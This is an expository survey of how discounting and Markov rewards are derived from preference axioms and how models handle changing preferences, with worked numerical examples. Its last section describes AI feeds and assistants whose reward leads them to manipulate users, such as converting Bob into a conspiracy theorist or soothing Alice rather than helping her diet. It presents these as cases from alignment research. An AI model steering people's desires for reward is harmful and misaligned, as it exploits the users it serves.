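Pitis also shows where the varying γ comes from. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of expected utility, the unit and zero point of an agent's scale are arbitrary, as they were for Aneri's ratings. Consider all the plans that begin with the same action. The agent can score them before acting, or afterward, when only the rest of each plan remains. Pitis requires the ranking to be the same both times, a condition he calls dynamic consistency. Two such scales that always agree on the ranking of gambles can differ only in unit and zero point, so for some number R and some positive number γ

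score before acting = R + γ × expected score after acting.

R is the reward for the action, and γ is its discount factor. The argument allows γ to differ between actions, and even to be 1 or more, provided that the distant future eventually stops mattering. Suppose a walker on the high path trips half the time and slides to the middle, where her plan is to jump down at her next step, which is worth 80. With a reward of 25 and a γ of 1.2, trying to stay high is worth 182.5, since 25 + 1.2 × (0.5 × 182.5 + 0.5 × 80) = 182.5. The total would be infinite if she never tripped, but the chance of that is zero.

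### Bowling and colleagues' theorem

Bowling and colleagues start from preferences over histories and drop the assumption that the world is a Markov decision process. A history h is a finite sequence of steps, each consisting of an observation and an action. If t is a single step, t·h is the history that begins with t and continues with h. The agent ranks both histories and gambles over them, and the ranking must satisfy the four axioms of expected utility.

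| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent can compare any two gambles. |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C. |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better. |
| Continuity | If A is better than B, and B than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. |

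These four are enough if the reward for a step may depend on the entire history before it. We can simply define the reward as the amount by which the step changes the utility of the history so far. But the agent would then need to remember everything that had ever happened to it. Bowling and colleagues want a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the current step, and for this they add an axiom called *temporal γ-indifference*. For every step t there must be a number γ(t) from 0 to 1 such that, for any A and B,

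p(t·A) + (1 − p)B ~ p(t·B) + (1 − p)A

where p is the probability 1/(1 + γ(t)). This generalizes the test with the fair coin and the extra step, in which someone with γ = 0.9 minded more if the better future was delayed. We can restore her indifference by weighting the coin so that the delayed future has a probability of 1/1.9, or about 53 percent, and the other about 47 percent. If the futures are worth 10 and 6 and the extra step has a reward of 2, the two sides come to:

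- delaying the better future: (2 + 0.9 × 10)/1.9 + (0.9 × 6)/1.9 = 8.63
- delaying the worse future: (2 + 0.9 × 6)/1.9 + (0.9 × 10)/1.9 = 8.63

An agent satisfies all five axioms if and only if the utility u of her histories follows the rule

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

with a utility of 0 for the empty history. The proof in one direction is short. Expected utility turns the indifference into the equation u(t·A) + γ(t)u(B) = u(t·B) + γ(t)u(A). If B is the empty history, u(B) is 0 and t·B is just the step t. Calling the utility of that single step r(t) gives the rule.

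A three-step example shows that the rule produces a discounted sum. The rewards are 2, 5 and 4, and γ is 0.9 for the first step and 0.5 for the second. Working backward, the last step is worth 4, the last two are worth 5 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, and all three are worth 2 + 0.9 × 7 = 8.3. Adding forward gives the same total, 2 + 0.9 × 5 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 4 = 8.3.

The proof of the other direction, that every such reward satisfies the axioms, had a gap. In the version published in 2023, Bowling and colleagues checked the fifth axiom only for pairs of definite histories, although it also covers gambles. Their revision of December 2026 leaves the theorem itself unchanged but adds a lemma that extends the rule to gambles. It also lists the rule among the theorem's conditions, where the earlier text had written it as a definition. The lemma relies on the fact that we can average and discount in either order.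 Suppose a step with a reward of 2 and a γ of 0.9 leads to an even chance of 10 or 6. We can discount the average and add the reward, which gives 2 + 0.9 × 8 = 9.2, or do the same for each outcome, which gives 11 and 7.4, and then average those to get 9.2 again.

The agent's preferences determine γ(t) exactly, and determine the rewards up to a choice of unit. If a step has a nonzero reward, γ(t) is the ratio of the value of taking it twice in a row to the value of taking it once, minus 1. For the step with a reward of 2 and a γ of 0.9, this is 3.8/2 − 1 = 0.9. In Fishburn and Rubinstein's framework, choices between single dated rewards couldn't distinguish a γ of 0.8 from one of 0.64. Preferences between gambles can, because they measure how much better one history is than another by the risks an agent will take. Someone who thinks of reward as felt satisfaction may doubt that this is the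 same quantity.

### Equal weighting needs a stronger axiom

If γ(t) may be any positive number, temporal γ-indifference is equivalent to memorylessness, a simpler condition from Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022). Memorylessness means that putting the same step in front of two futures never changes which is better. To get equal weighting, they need a stronger condition, which they call additivity. It requires that replacing one past with another never changes a comparison, even when the futures are part of larger gambles. This is stricter than additivity in the ordinary sense, since a discounted sum violates it.

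Suppose futures A and B are worth 10 and 6, and an agent can choose between an even chance of A or nothing and an even chance of B or something worth 3.8. The prizes total 10 in the first gamble and 9.8 in the second, so she chooses the first. Now suppose a step with a reward of 2 and a γ of 0.9 comes before A and B only. A and B become worth 11 and 7.4, so the totals are 11 and 11.2, and she chooses the second gamble. She still prefers A to B, as memorylessness requires, but the gap has shrunk from 4 to 3.6, which violates the stricter condition. Bowling and colleagues prove that adding this condition to the four expected-utility axioms gives γ = 1 at every step, and that no weaker condition would suffice, since any agent with γ = 1 satisfies this one.

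Someone can therefore follow all the axioms of expected utility, rank futures the same way whatever came before, and still discount. If discounting is a mistake, it isn't one that violates the axioms of rational choice. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to derive Sidgwick's principle from consistency, though Sidgwick never tried to. He could endorse the stricter condition as self-evident, as he did his own axiom.

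The theorem also allows equal weighting (γ = 1), which Koopmans's conditions excluded. Bowling and colleagues use finite histories, and they compare two policies on an endless task by checking whether one eventually becomes at least as good as the other and stays so, much as the overtaking criterion does.

A γ that depends on what happens also differs from a preference for having goods early. In the cliff example, a step on the high path multiplies the value of the walker's future by 0.5 and a step on the low path multiplies it by 0.9, although both take the same time. Because the weights depend on events, the better first step can depend on what follows, which can't happen in a plain weighted sum. If what follows is worth 50, starting with a high step gives 25 + 0.5 × 50 = 50 and starting with a middle step gives 0.875 × 50 = 43.75. If what follows is worth 80, the totals are 65 and 70,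 so the middle step is better. Koopmans's independence condition rules out this kind of reversal.

### Goals that break the axioms

An early step can change how much the rest matters, but it can't change which continuation is better. In 2021, David Abel and others published an example that violates this restriction. A program moves between two rooms and has two actions in each. Its designer accepts either policy that takes action 1 in one room and action 2 in the other, but rejects any policy that takes the same action in both.

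No Markov reward expresses this goal. Suppose the program alternates between the rooms and γ is constant. The two acceptable policies together use each action once in each room, and so do the two unacceptable ones. Both pairs therefore have the same total return, which means the acceptable policies can't both have higher returns than both unacceptable ones. Letting γ vary doesn't help, because the fifth axiom requires one ranking of the second room's actions whatever happened before, but the designer wants action 2 there if the program took action 1 in the first room, and action 1 if it took action 2. Callender's diner, who wants fish on most days but never after fish, breaks the axiom in the same way.

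The remedy is also the same. If the state records what the program did in the first room, an ordinary reward can favor doing something different in the second. Other goals require the state to record other things. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between a further 0 and a further 1. If it always takes the 1, its total is 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it chooses the opposite of what it got, its total is always 1. An agent that subtracts more than twice the variance from the average will prefer the second policy, which it can follow only if it remembers the first reward. The return ignores rewards the agent has already received. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) adds a running total of them to the state and shows that this is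 enough for many goals that involve risk.

A longer memory can't fix preferences that violate completeness, the axiom that any two outcomes can be compared. Abel and colleagues mention the view that some values, such as happiness and justice, have no common measure, and ask how anyone would score a walk on the beach and a breakfast on the same scale. Anyone who writes down a reward function has already assumed completeness. A person who can't rank a life of adventure against a quiet one violates the axiom, and it isn't obvious that she should satisfy it.

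Independence is also open to dispute. Many learning programs choose actions at random, with better actions more likely, and receive a bonus for keeping their choices spread out. With a common form of the bonus, a choice between two actions worth 10 each can be worth about 10.7. Under independence it would be worth exactly 10, the same as a coin toss between them. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, applies the axiom only to events that the world imposes on the agent, and interprets the extra 0.7 as the value of being able to choose. Together with dynamic consistency, the restricted axiom still yields a reward and a varying γ for the agent's fixed plans, but the sum then includes the value of being able to choose, which is not part of any individual outcome.

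### What remains without continuity

Continuity excludes absolute priorities. Suppose someone considers a disaster so bad that no benefit could justify even the smallest added chance of it. She prefers a good safe outcome to a mediocre safe one, and the mediocre one to the disaster. Continuity requires some gamble between the good outcome and the disaster to be as good to her as the mediocre outcome, but she considers every gamble that risks the disaster worse.

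Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, keep the other three expected-utility axioms and memorylessness. They build on a result that the mathematician Melvin Hausner published in 1954: without continuity, an agent's utilities are lists of numbers, which we compare as we compare words in a dictionary. The first number decides, and the second matters only if the first numbers are equal. For sequences, they prove that

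u(e·τ) = r(e) + Γ(e)u(τ)

where e is an event, τ is the sequence that follows, r(e) is now a list of rewards, and Γ(e) is a table of multipliers that takes the place of γ. If they also assume temporal γ-indifference with one constant γ, they get an ordinary discounted sum of lists. So continuity is what makes the reward a single number. Discounting and adding up don't depend on it.

Two numbers are enough to compare plans when one outcome is intolerable. The first is minus the probability of the disaster, and the second is the expected return, with disasters counted as 0. Suppose an event has a reward of 5 and a γ of 0.9, and what follows has a 10 percent chance of disaster and is otherwise worth 10. The pair is −0.1 and 0.9 × (5 + 0.9 × 10) = 12.6. A safe plan worth 1 has the pair 0 and 1, and it is better because 0 is greater than −0.1.

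The first number gives a disaster in a hundred steps the same weight as a disaster now, while the second discounts later rewards. Disasters get equal weight whenever they happen because the agent refuses to trade any safety for reward. If later disasters counted for less, an ordinary benefit still couldn't outweigh one, but the agent might accept a higher total risk of disaster to postpone it. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that goals with such strict priorities may be uncommon in practice.

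### One ranking for all dates

All of these theorems start from a single, fixed ranking. Pitis explicitly assumes that preferences don't depend on the date or on the earlier history. In Bowling and colleagues' model, the only change as time passes is that the agent learns how an uncertain part of the history turned out, while its preferences stay the same.

The concertgoer has two rankings. Today she scores the concert in two weeks at 10 and a dinner on the same evening at 6. When the evening comes, she scores the concert at 4 and the dinner still at 6. Each ranking can satisfy all five axioms, and the theorem gives a reward function and a discount factor for each, but no way to choose between them. Pitis's dynamic consistency excludes her because it requires her to rank plans for that evening the same way before and after the two weeks. He presents it as a requirement on how an agent plans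 when its preferences are already fixed, so it gives no reason to think that losing interest in music is irrational.

Pitis also gives a method for making history-dependent preferences independent of history. He counts two histories as leading to the same state only if the agent would rank all later plans the same way after both. The concertgoer's loss of interest then becomes a change of state, like the wearing out of a machine. But this requires comparing a plan that begins when she is keen with one that begins when she is bored. Pitis obtains such comparisons by imagining a choice behind a "veil of ignorance", Rawls's term for choosing without knowing which position one will occupy. He admits that an agent's behavior can't reveal these comparisons, because it only chooses among plans that start from its present state. Pettigrew faced the same difficulty when he tried to put Aneri's present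 and later selves on one scale.

Even with the larger set of states, the concertgoer has to be dynamically consistent. She could adopt her bored self's scores from the start, or give her two selves equal weight and use the average on both dates. The average would be 7 for the concert and 6 for the dinner, so she would have to sit through the concert even though she would rather be at dinner by that evening.

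## Discounting and other substitutes for changing values, 2017 to 2026

Researchers rarely model the concertgoer with two rankings and then ask which should count. They usually keep one reward function and adjust the weights or the states, most easily by discounting, until a single sum fits values that vary over time.

### Discounting in place of a fading desire

Suppose a woman buys a season ticket. The first concert is worth 10 to her, and her interest fades by a tenth from each concert to the next. She weights all the concerts equally. Her brother never loses interest, so every concert is worth 10 to him, but he discounts with γ = 0.9.

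| Concert | Her reward × weight | His reward × weight | Contribution to either return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 × 1 | 10 × 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 9 × 1 | 10 × 0.9 | 9 |
| 3 | 8.1 × 1 | 10 × 0.81 | 8.1 |
| 4 | 7.29 × 1 | 10 × 0.729 | 7.29 |

A return depends only on the product of each reward and its weight, so the ticket has the same value for both siblings, however long the season. A designer who knows that users tire of things can therefore keep the reward constant, set γ to 0.9 and get the right total. But Sidgwick would judge the siblings differently. The sister values each concert at what it will be worth to her when it comes, while her brother undervalues every concert after the first.

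The substitution fails when they choose again later. By the sixth concert, her interest has fallen to 5.9, so she should accept if a friend invites her to a dinner worth 6 that evening. Her brother's discounting starts afresh with each decision, always giving the present a weight of 1. The sixth concert is therefore worth 10 to him when it arrives, and he turns down the same dinner.

A discount factor also scales all rewards at a given time equally, while desires can change in different directions. Suppose a woman's interest in concerts starts at 10 and falls by a tenth each year, while her interest in gardening starts at 4 and rises by a tenth each year. After five years, they are 5.9 and 6.4, so she should spend her evenings in the garden. With constant rewards of 10 and 4, concerts would win every year, whatever weight the year had. To reproduce the change, we would need separate discount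 factors, with a γ of 0.9 for concerts and 1.1 for gardening.

A γ above 1 can make a model postpone a reward forever. Suppose a man's wish to see Venice starts at 10, grows by 10% a year for ten years and then levels off at about 26. If every year is weighted equally, he should go in the tenth year. If a model replaces this growth with a constant reward of 10 and a γ of 1.1, a trip now is always worth 10 and a trip next year is always worth 11, so he never goes.

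Desires that come and go cause a different problem. If someone loves skiing in winter but has no interest in it in summer, skiing six months away needs a low weight when she plans in January and a high weight when she plans in July. A weight that depends only on delay would be the same in both cases.

### What a person's choices reveal

Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, consider someone deciding when to collect a reward that grows while she waits. She should wait as long as the reward grows faster than she discounts it, and collect it when the two rates are equal. If the enjoyment in a bottle of wine equals its age in years, its growth rate is about 1 divided by its age, which falls to 5 percent at 20 years. Someone who discounts by 5 percent a year should open it then, but so should someone who discounts by 2 percent and is losing her taste for wine by 3 percent a year, or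 someone who doesn't discount at all and is losing her taste by 5 percent. The date she opens the bottle therefore shows only the sum of her discount rate and the rate at which she is losing her taste for wine.

Most of Tannira and Bettencourt's examples involve changes in a person's circumstances. Food spoils, so people may seem to discount it more steeply than money even if they care equally about the future in both cases. In their model of retirement, everyone discounts only for the risk of death, which is the same for all. Workers with more education still retire later, because their wages keep rising for longer. An observer who looked only at retirement dates might conclude that these workers were more patient.

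Feelings about waiting can also obscure a person's discount rate. Suppose someone discounts by 5 percent a year, and each year of dreading a loss is as bad for her as 2.5 percent of the loss itself. At short delays, she will seem to discount losses by only 2.5 percent a year.

Tannira and Bettencourt recommend that experimenters measure the growth of rewards separately from the risks of waiting. This is possible with wages or a ripening crop, but harder with a desire, because a person's choices are the usual evidence of how strong her desires are. One could ask her how much she enjoyed each evening, but that assumes she means the same thing by "8 out of 10" from one year to the next.

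An observer who knows exactly how a person discounts may still be unable to work out her rewards. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) studies programs that infer what people want from what they do. Suppose one step of delay halves a reward's weight for her, and she is indifferent between 10 now and a package that brings one reward now and another at the next step. The package could be 0 and then 20, 5 and then 10, or 10 and then 0, since all three have a present value of 10. If the two rewards always come together, the observer can't determine from her choices which version it is. But with equal weights, the three versions are worth 20, 15 and 10, so a program designed to count all her moments equally could not determine whether the package was twice as good as the 10 or no better.

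Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. In nearly every task that has to end within a fixed number of steps, for any reward function there is another that fits the person's behavior equally well but leads to different behavior when delayed rewards are weighted differently. This holds whenever the new weights discount the first step of delay differently from the person's own, even if the program can observe her forever. So a program that learns a person's rewards from her choices alone and then corrects her impatience cannot be sure of serving her well.

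### Hyperbolic weights from an unknown risk

A known, constant risk of loss gives exponential weights, as with the concert series that might fold. In 1998 the evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou showed that an unknown risk can produce *hyperbolic* weights, which equal 1/(1 + kt) for a delay of t. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues applied his result to reinforcement learning in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019).

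The simplest version has k = 1. Let γ be the chance that a promised reward survives each step, and suppose the person thinks that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The chance that the reward survives t steps is then the average of γ^t:

∫₀¹ γ^t dγ = 1/(1 + t)

This gives weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Sozou's version describes the risk by a rate λ, so that the chance of surviving for a time t is e^(−λt). If λ has an exponential distribution with mean k, which makes high risks less likely than low ones, the average is

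∫₀^∞ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) · e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt)

The weights fall quickly at first because very risky promises tend to fail early. A promise that has lasted nine steps is probably safe, so another step of delay adds little risk. Tannira and Bettencourt give a more general formula in which the weights become exponential as the person becomes certain how large the risk is.

A person can have these weights without any preference about time. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* notes that Sozou assumes a delayed reward is worth its expected value, which leaves out impatience. Someone who accepts Sidgwick's principle could therefore discount hyperbolically for risk and still give every satisfaction the same weight. Cavatorta and Groom (2019) show that an experimenter could mistake people who discount exponentially, but doubt that a payment will arrive, for hyperbolic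 discounters. But the risk of death can explain only a small part of people's impatience. Tannira and Bettencourt report that it predicts discount rates ten to a hundred times lower than those observed.

An unknown risk also fails to explain preference reversals. The person with weights of 1/(1 + delay) preferred a reward of 15 at step 6 to one of 10 at step 5, but took the 10 when step 5 arrived. But if her weights come from an unknown risk, five steps without a loss are evidence that the risk is low. The chance of getting through the sixth step without a loss is now 1/7 divided by 1/6, or 6/7. She therefore waits, because the 15 is now worth about 12.9 to her, which is more than 10.

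In *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2005), Dasgupta and Maskin objected that Sozou's model predicts the opposite of a reversal, since a person should become more willing to wait as time passes. That is correct if each reward faces its own risk at the same unknown rate, because the survival of both is then stronger evidence that the rate is low. In that case, the 15 would be worth 13.75 at step 5. If a single event would destroy both rewards, her comparison stays the same throughout. She doesn't switch to the 10 in either case.

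Dasgupta and Maskin explain reversals by uncertainty about when a reward will arrive. In their example, a blackbird chooses between a raspberry bush and a blackberry bush, but crows may eat the fruit first. Suppose the raspberries are worth 10 and have a 20 percent chance of ripening tomorrow and an 80 percent chance of ripening the day after. The blackberries are worth 12.5, with a 20 percent chance of ripening on each of the next three days and a 40 percent chance of ripening on the fourth. Each day, the crows have a 20 percent chance of eating all the fruit.

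| When the bird chooses | Expected value of raspberries | Expected value of blackberries |
|---|---|---|
| today | 6.72 | 6.93 |
| tomorrow, if no fruit has ripened or gone | 8.00 | 7.70 |

The bird should start with the blackberries and switch tomorrow. By then it will have lost the chance of an early meal from either bush, and this loss matters more for the larger meal. The switch is a sensible response to new information, so it doesn't show that the bird weights time inconsistently. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that evolution turned this kind of response into an urge, which can mislead animals and people when the dates are certain, as in a laboratory.

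### Acting on weights that are not exponential

Hyperbolic weights are averages of exponential ones, so Fedus and colleagues could build a hyperbolic program from standard parts. It learns separate values for many discount factors and combines them. However, *Decoupling Time and Risk* points out that the program's choices don't depend on how many steps have passed. It gives a reward one step away the same weight after a hundred steps as after none, although those hundred steps are evidence that the risk is low.

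In an example from Skalse and Abate, a person can buy a gym membership, with a reward of −1, then exercise, with a reward of −16, and then enjoy the benefits, with a reward of 30. With weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, compared with 0 for staying at home. Once she has bought the membership, she applies the same weights starting with exercise, and the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 15 = −1.

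Skalse and Abate describe three ways she could act. If she is *resolute*, she follows her first plan and exercises. If she is *naïve*, she buys the membership and doesn't use it. If she is *sophisticated*, she foresees that she wouldn't use it and never joins. With exponential weights, she would always act the same way in all three cases. An observer who sees her stay at home can't tell whether she thinks exercise isn't worth the trouble or doesn't trust herself to do it.

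*Decoupling Time and Risk* takes the resolute approach. A designer can choose any list of weights d₀, d₁, d₂ and so on that never rises, and attach them to the steps of a task. From step t onward, the program maximizes

(d_t·r_t + d_{t+1}·r_{t+1} + …)/d_t

Each step therefore has its own discount factor, d_{t+1}/d_t. With weights of 1/(1 + t), this factor is 1/2 at the start and 10/11 by step 9. In the gym example, once she has joined, the benefits have a weight of (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3, so exercise is worth −16 + 20 = 4 and she does it. The program needs the current step and, for most of the method, the time when the task ends, because it works backward from there. For endless tasks, it uses the chosen weights up to a certain step and then switches to exponential ones.

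This gives a designer much more control than a single γ. In one example, an agent on a grid walks to one of six targets at different distances. The two nearest each give a large payoff half the time and nothing otherwise. Another gives a guaranteed payoff of 20, and the farthest gives an even chance of 40 or 30. The best target depends on both the weights and the agent's attitude to risk.

| Attitude to risk | Best target with γ = 0.8 | Best target with weights 1/(1 + t) |
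|---|---|---|
| indifferent | 2 | 1 |
| moderately averse | 3 | 5 |
| strongly averse | 4 | 6 |

The hyperbolic weights fall faster than the exponential ones at first and more slowly later. An agent that doesn't mind risk therefore takes a closer gamble, while a cautious one walks farther for a safer payoff. But everything that happens at a step still gets the same weight, so the weights can't make music matter less and gardening more. They are also fixed at the start, so a later change of mind doesn't affect them.

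*Beyond the Bellman Recursion* (2026) lets the weights change with the date of decision. From date s, a reward at date t has a weight of 1/(1 + k(s)(t − s)), where k(s) is the person's impatience on date s. A reward of 15 one step away is worth 7.5 to her on a day when k is 1, and 12 when k is 0.25. The method looks for an equilibrium, a policy that none of her later selves would want to abandon as long as the others keep to it. This is close to Strotz's advice to choose the best plan that one will actually follow. The method suits changes in a person's patience but not changes in what she wants, because the same k(s) applies to all her rewards.

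### Two aims with different discount factors

Reversals can also arise when a model combines aims that are each consistent on their own. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) mentions a household robot that serves a married couple, Alice and Bob. Suppose they agree on the score of every reward, but Alice discounts with γ = 0.9 and Bob with γ = 0.5, and the robot averages their discount weights.

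| Delay | Alice's weight | Bob's weight | Average | Factor for one more step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.125 | 0.427 | 0.84 |

The discount factor for each further step keeps rising toward 0.9, because Bob gives distant rewards so little weight that Alice's weight makes up nearly all of the average. *Hyperbolic Discounting of the Far-Distant Future* (Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko, 2017) recalls a similar result by the economist Martin Weitzman, that someone who discounts exponentially but doesn't know the right rate should apply the lowest rate they consider possible to the far future.

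Now suppose the robot can get the couple 10 at step 2 or 13.5 at step 3. Alice always prefers the 13.5, and Bob always prefers the 10. At the start, the robot's average of their discounted values is 5.3 for the 10 and 5.8 for the 13.5, so it plans to wait. When step 2 arrives, the 13.5 has a weight of 0.7 and is worth 9.45, so the robot takes the 10, even though neither Alice nor Bob has changed their mind.

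One person with two aims can have the same problem, and it can ruin her plans. In Pitis's example, the Procrastinator's Peril, she either works or plays at each step. Playing has a reward of 0.5, discounted with γ = 0.5, and working has a reward of 0.3, discounted with γ = 0.9. She adds the two returns.

| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |
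| work forever | 3.00 |
| play forever | 1.00 |

Her best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow she faces the same choice with the same numbers, so she plays again. She ends up playing forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that no choice of fixed weights avoids this. He requires each aim, and the combination, to satisfy the axioms of expected utility and dynamic consistency. He also requires that if two plans are equally good under every aim, they are equally good under the combination. Harsanyi had shown that the combined value must then be a weighted sum of the separate values. The robot's combined value is therefore *a* times Alice's value plus *b* times Bob's, where *a* and *b* are fixed and nonzero.

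Take two plans with the same first step, and let A and B be the differences between their values for Alice and for Bob, judged from the next step. Judged from today, these differences are 0.9A and 0.5B. If the robot has its own discount factor γ and is dynamically consistent, then for every such pair of plans

0.9aA + 0.5bB = γ(aA + bB)

When Bob is indifferent between the plans, B is 0 and γ has to be 0.9. When Alice is indifferent, A is 0 and γ has to be 0.5. The robot can't satisfy both conditions, so people or aims with different discount factors can't be consistently combined in this way.

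Pitis's remedy is to let the weights a and b depend on what has already happened. After each step, the program multiplies the weight of each aim by that aim's own discount factor. It stores only one extra number per aim. In the Procrastinator's Peril, play has a weight of 0.5 after the first step and work has a weight of 0.9. Starting work is now worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. Playing once more is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so she starts work.

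The same arithmetic describes someone who starts out thinking that a promise is equally likely to have a 0.9 or a 0.5 chance of surviving each step. After it survives two steps, she is about 76 percent confident of the higher figure, and she discounts the next step by a factor of 0.81. Her evidence supports that change. The robot shifts weight from Bob to Alice at the same pace, but it has learned nothing that makes Bob's wishes less important. After ten steps, it gives Alice's wishes 357 times the weight of Bob's, although he still cares about each new day as much as she does.

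So the remedy lets the first step's preferences override all later ones. Pitis objects that people should not be "stuck implementing the preferences of our ancestors". One alternative is to follow the first plan for a limited number of steps and then reset the weights. Someone who plays once and then works for 30 steps does better by her original preferences than if she had worked forever, no matter what she does afterward.

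His other proposal is *historical discounting*, which gradually reduces the influence of old preferences. At each step, the program combines the weights it has carried forward, which get a share η (eta), with the weights that fit current preferences, which get the rest. Pitis applies this to the example of a person who, over ten steps, comes to value a break every ten steps instead of constant play.

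| η | Best course of action | Value by her first preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | play for 5 steps, then once every 10 | 2.64 |
| 0.5 | play for 3 steps, then once every 10 | 2.93 |
| 0.9 | play once, work for 14 steps, then play once every 10 | 3.11 |
| 1 | play once, then work forever | 3.20 |

With η = 0.9, she loses about 3 percent of the value of her first plan and still gets the breaks she comes to want. This seems a reasonable compromise, though it gives up strict consistency over time, and the theorem doesn't determine what η should be. η plays much the same role as the weight Pettigrew gives to past selves.

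### Putting the change into the state

Pitis's extra numbers enlarge the state, as recording the previous day's wine did for the wine drinker. If the state includes the date, skiing can have a high reward in January and a low one in July. If it includes the discount factor, patience can vary as well. Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, note that economists already use such models, for example to explain how patient households come to own most of the wealth. They also cite John Stachurski and Junnan Zhang's result that the standard methods still work if the discount factor is below 1 on average in the long run. The discount factor can therefore rise above 1 for a time, as a growing desire would require.

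Including the entire history in the state would cover every case, but it is rarely practical. With two actions per step, there are over a million possible histories after 20 steps. The method in Pitis's 2019 paper treats histories as one state if they lead to the same preferences, but it can still produce infinitely many states from a finite model.

Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, works out the least information about the past that a model must keep. Two histories count as the same state if they end in the same physical situation, give every future plan the same value, and remain equivalent after any further shared step. Haskell proves that any other summary of the past that allows step-by-step evaluation must preserve at least these distinctions.

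Suppose a coffee drinker's habit today is half of yesterday's habit plus the number of cups she drank today, and her enjoyment tomorrow depends only on this habit. If she starts with no habit, drinking four cups one day and two the next gives her a habit of 2 + 2 = 4. Drinking none and then four also gives 4, so the model needs to store only the 4, not how many cups she drank each day. Likewise, the concertgoer's state may need only one extra entry, keen or bored, for Bellman's equation to apply.

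But someone still has to assign a reward to each state. Nagel's man rated his quiet old age at −5 when he was young and at 7 when he was old. We can add his age to the state, but the reward for a quiet old age could then be 7 if only concurrent desires count, −5 if only the young man's desires count, or 2 if we add both ratings. All three are acceptable Markov rewards.

The consistency conditions can be satisfied in more than one way, so they don't settle whether a person's present or future desires should prevail. Haskell assumes that a person agrees with her future self, so someone who knows she will be bored by the evening of the concert must choose the dinner today. Pitis's remedy for the procrastinator instead makes her later selves follow the preferences she had at the first step. Both people will keep to their plans and neither is exploitable, but the first always defers to her future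 desires and the second to her past ones.

Haskell also assumes that a person can compare the same plan after different histories, such as a traumatic past and a happy one. Pettigrew found these comparisons between selves hard to justify. Without them, the model can't determine whether she is better off staying keen on music or losing interest in it. This comparison becomes necessary once her actions can affect which of the two happens, because choosing her actions then also means choosing her future desires.

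## Human preferences that an AI system can change, 2024 to 2026

A person's own choices can change what she wants, but so can a news feed or a chatbot. In that case a program selects the actions that change her desires, and the reward its designers gave it determines which desires it steers her toward. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Micah Carroll and colleagues, modeled this problem formally in 2024, and several later papers build on it.

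The paper opens with an example in which Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order her fast food. Whatever the assistant does, it goes against one of her two requests. The problem gets worse if its designers trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, because soothing her worries about her health may increase her satisfaction more than helping her keep to the diet.

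### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In Carroll and colleagues' model, the system's actions can affect which reward function the person has next. As with Nagel's man, adding that function to the state doesn't determine which of her desires should be used to score each step.

The main example is Bob, whose feed can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. At the next step, he is a believer if the feed showed them and has his original views if it did nothing. The table gives his ratings of the two actions.

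| | Feed does nothing | Feed shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Believing Bob | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the designers score each step by the desires Bob has at that step and weight all steps equally. The first dose of conspiracy theories gets a reward of −100, because the original Bob hates it, but each later dose gets a reward of +100. The best policy then depends on the *horizon*, the number of steps whose rewards the system counts.

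| Horizon | Never influence Bob | Always influence Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

The system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keeps him that way whenever its horizon is longer than two steps. Carroll and colleagues think that feeds trained to maximize clicks over time have roughly this objective, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

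Scoring every step by Bob's initial desires protects the original Bob, who rates every dose of conspiracy theories at −100. But if Bob is already a believer when the system first meets him, it will keep feeding him conspiracy theories for a reward of 100 a step. If he happens to stop believing, it will convert him again over his objections. Asking him again later what he wants may not help, because the system will have kept him a believer and he will ask for more. Using initial desires can even lead a system to turn someone into a person who rejects those desires. An assistant that served the ambition of Parfit's poet would push him into a life of poetry that he would then hate.

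One might reply that if Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should rate the first dose below −100, low enough to outweigh everything his later self would gain. Carroll and colleagues answer that the believing Bob could then raise his own ratings, and neither Bob would have a reason to stop. That is a good answer if the ratings are like votes. If they measure felt satisfaction, neither Bob is free to adjust them, and someone who thinks only satisfaction counts may have to accept that converting Bob is good for him.

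The same numbers fit a more sympathetic case. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and she doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she wants the nudges, even when she is tired. Many people who object to converting Bob would approve of nudging Diana. But no formula that uses only the rewards and the effects of each action can treat the two cases differently. To separate them, we need to know something else, such as whether Bob's new beliefs are true.

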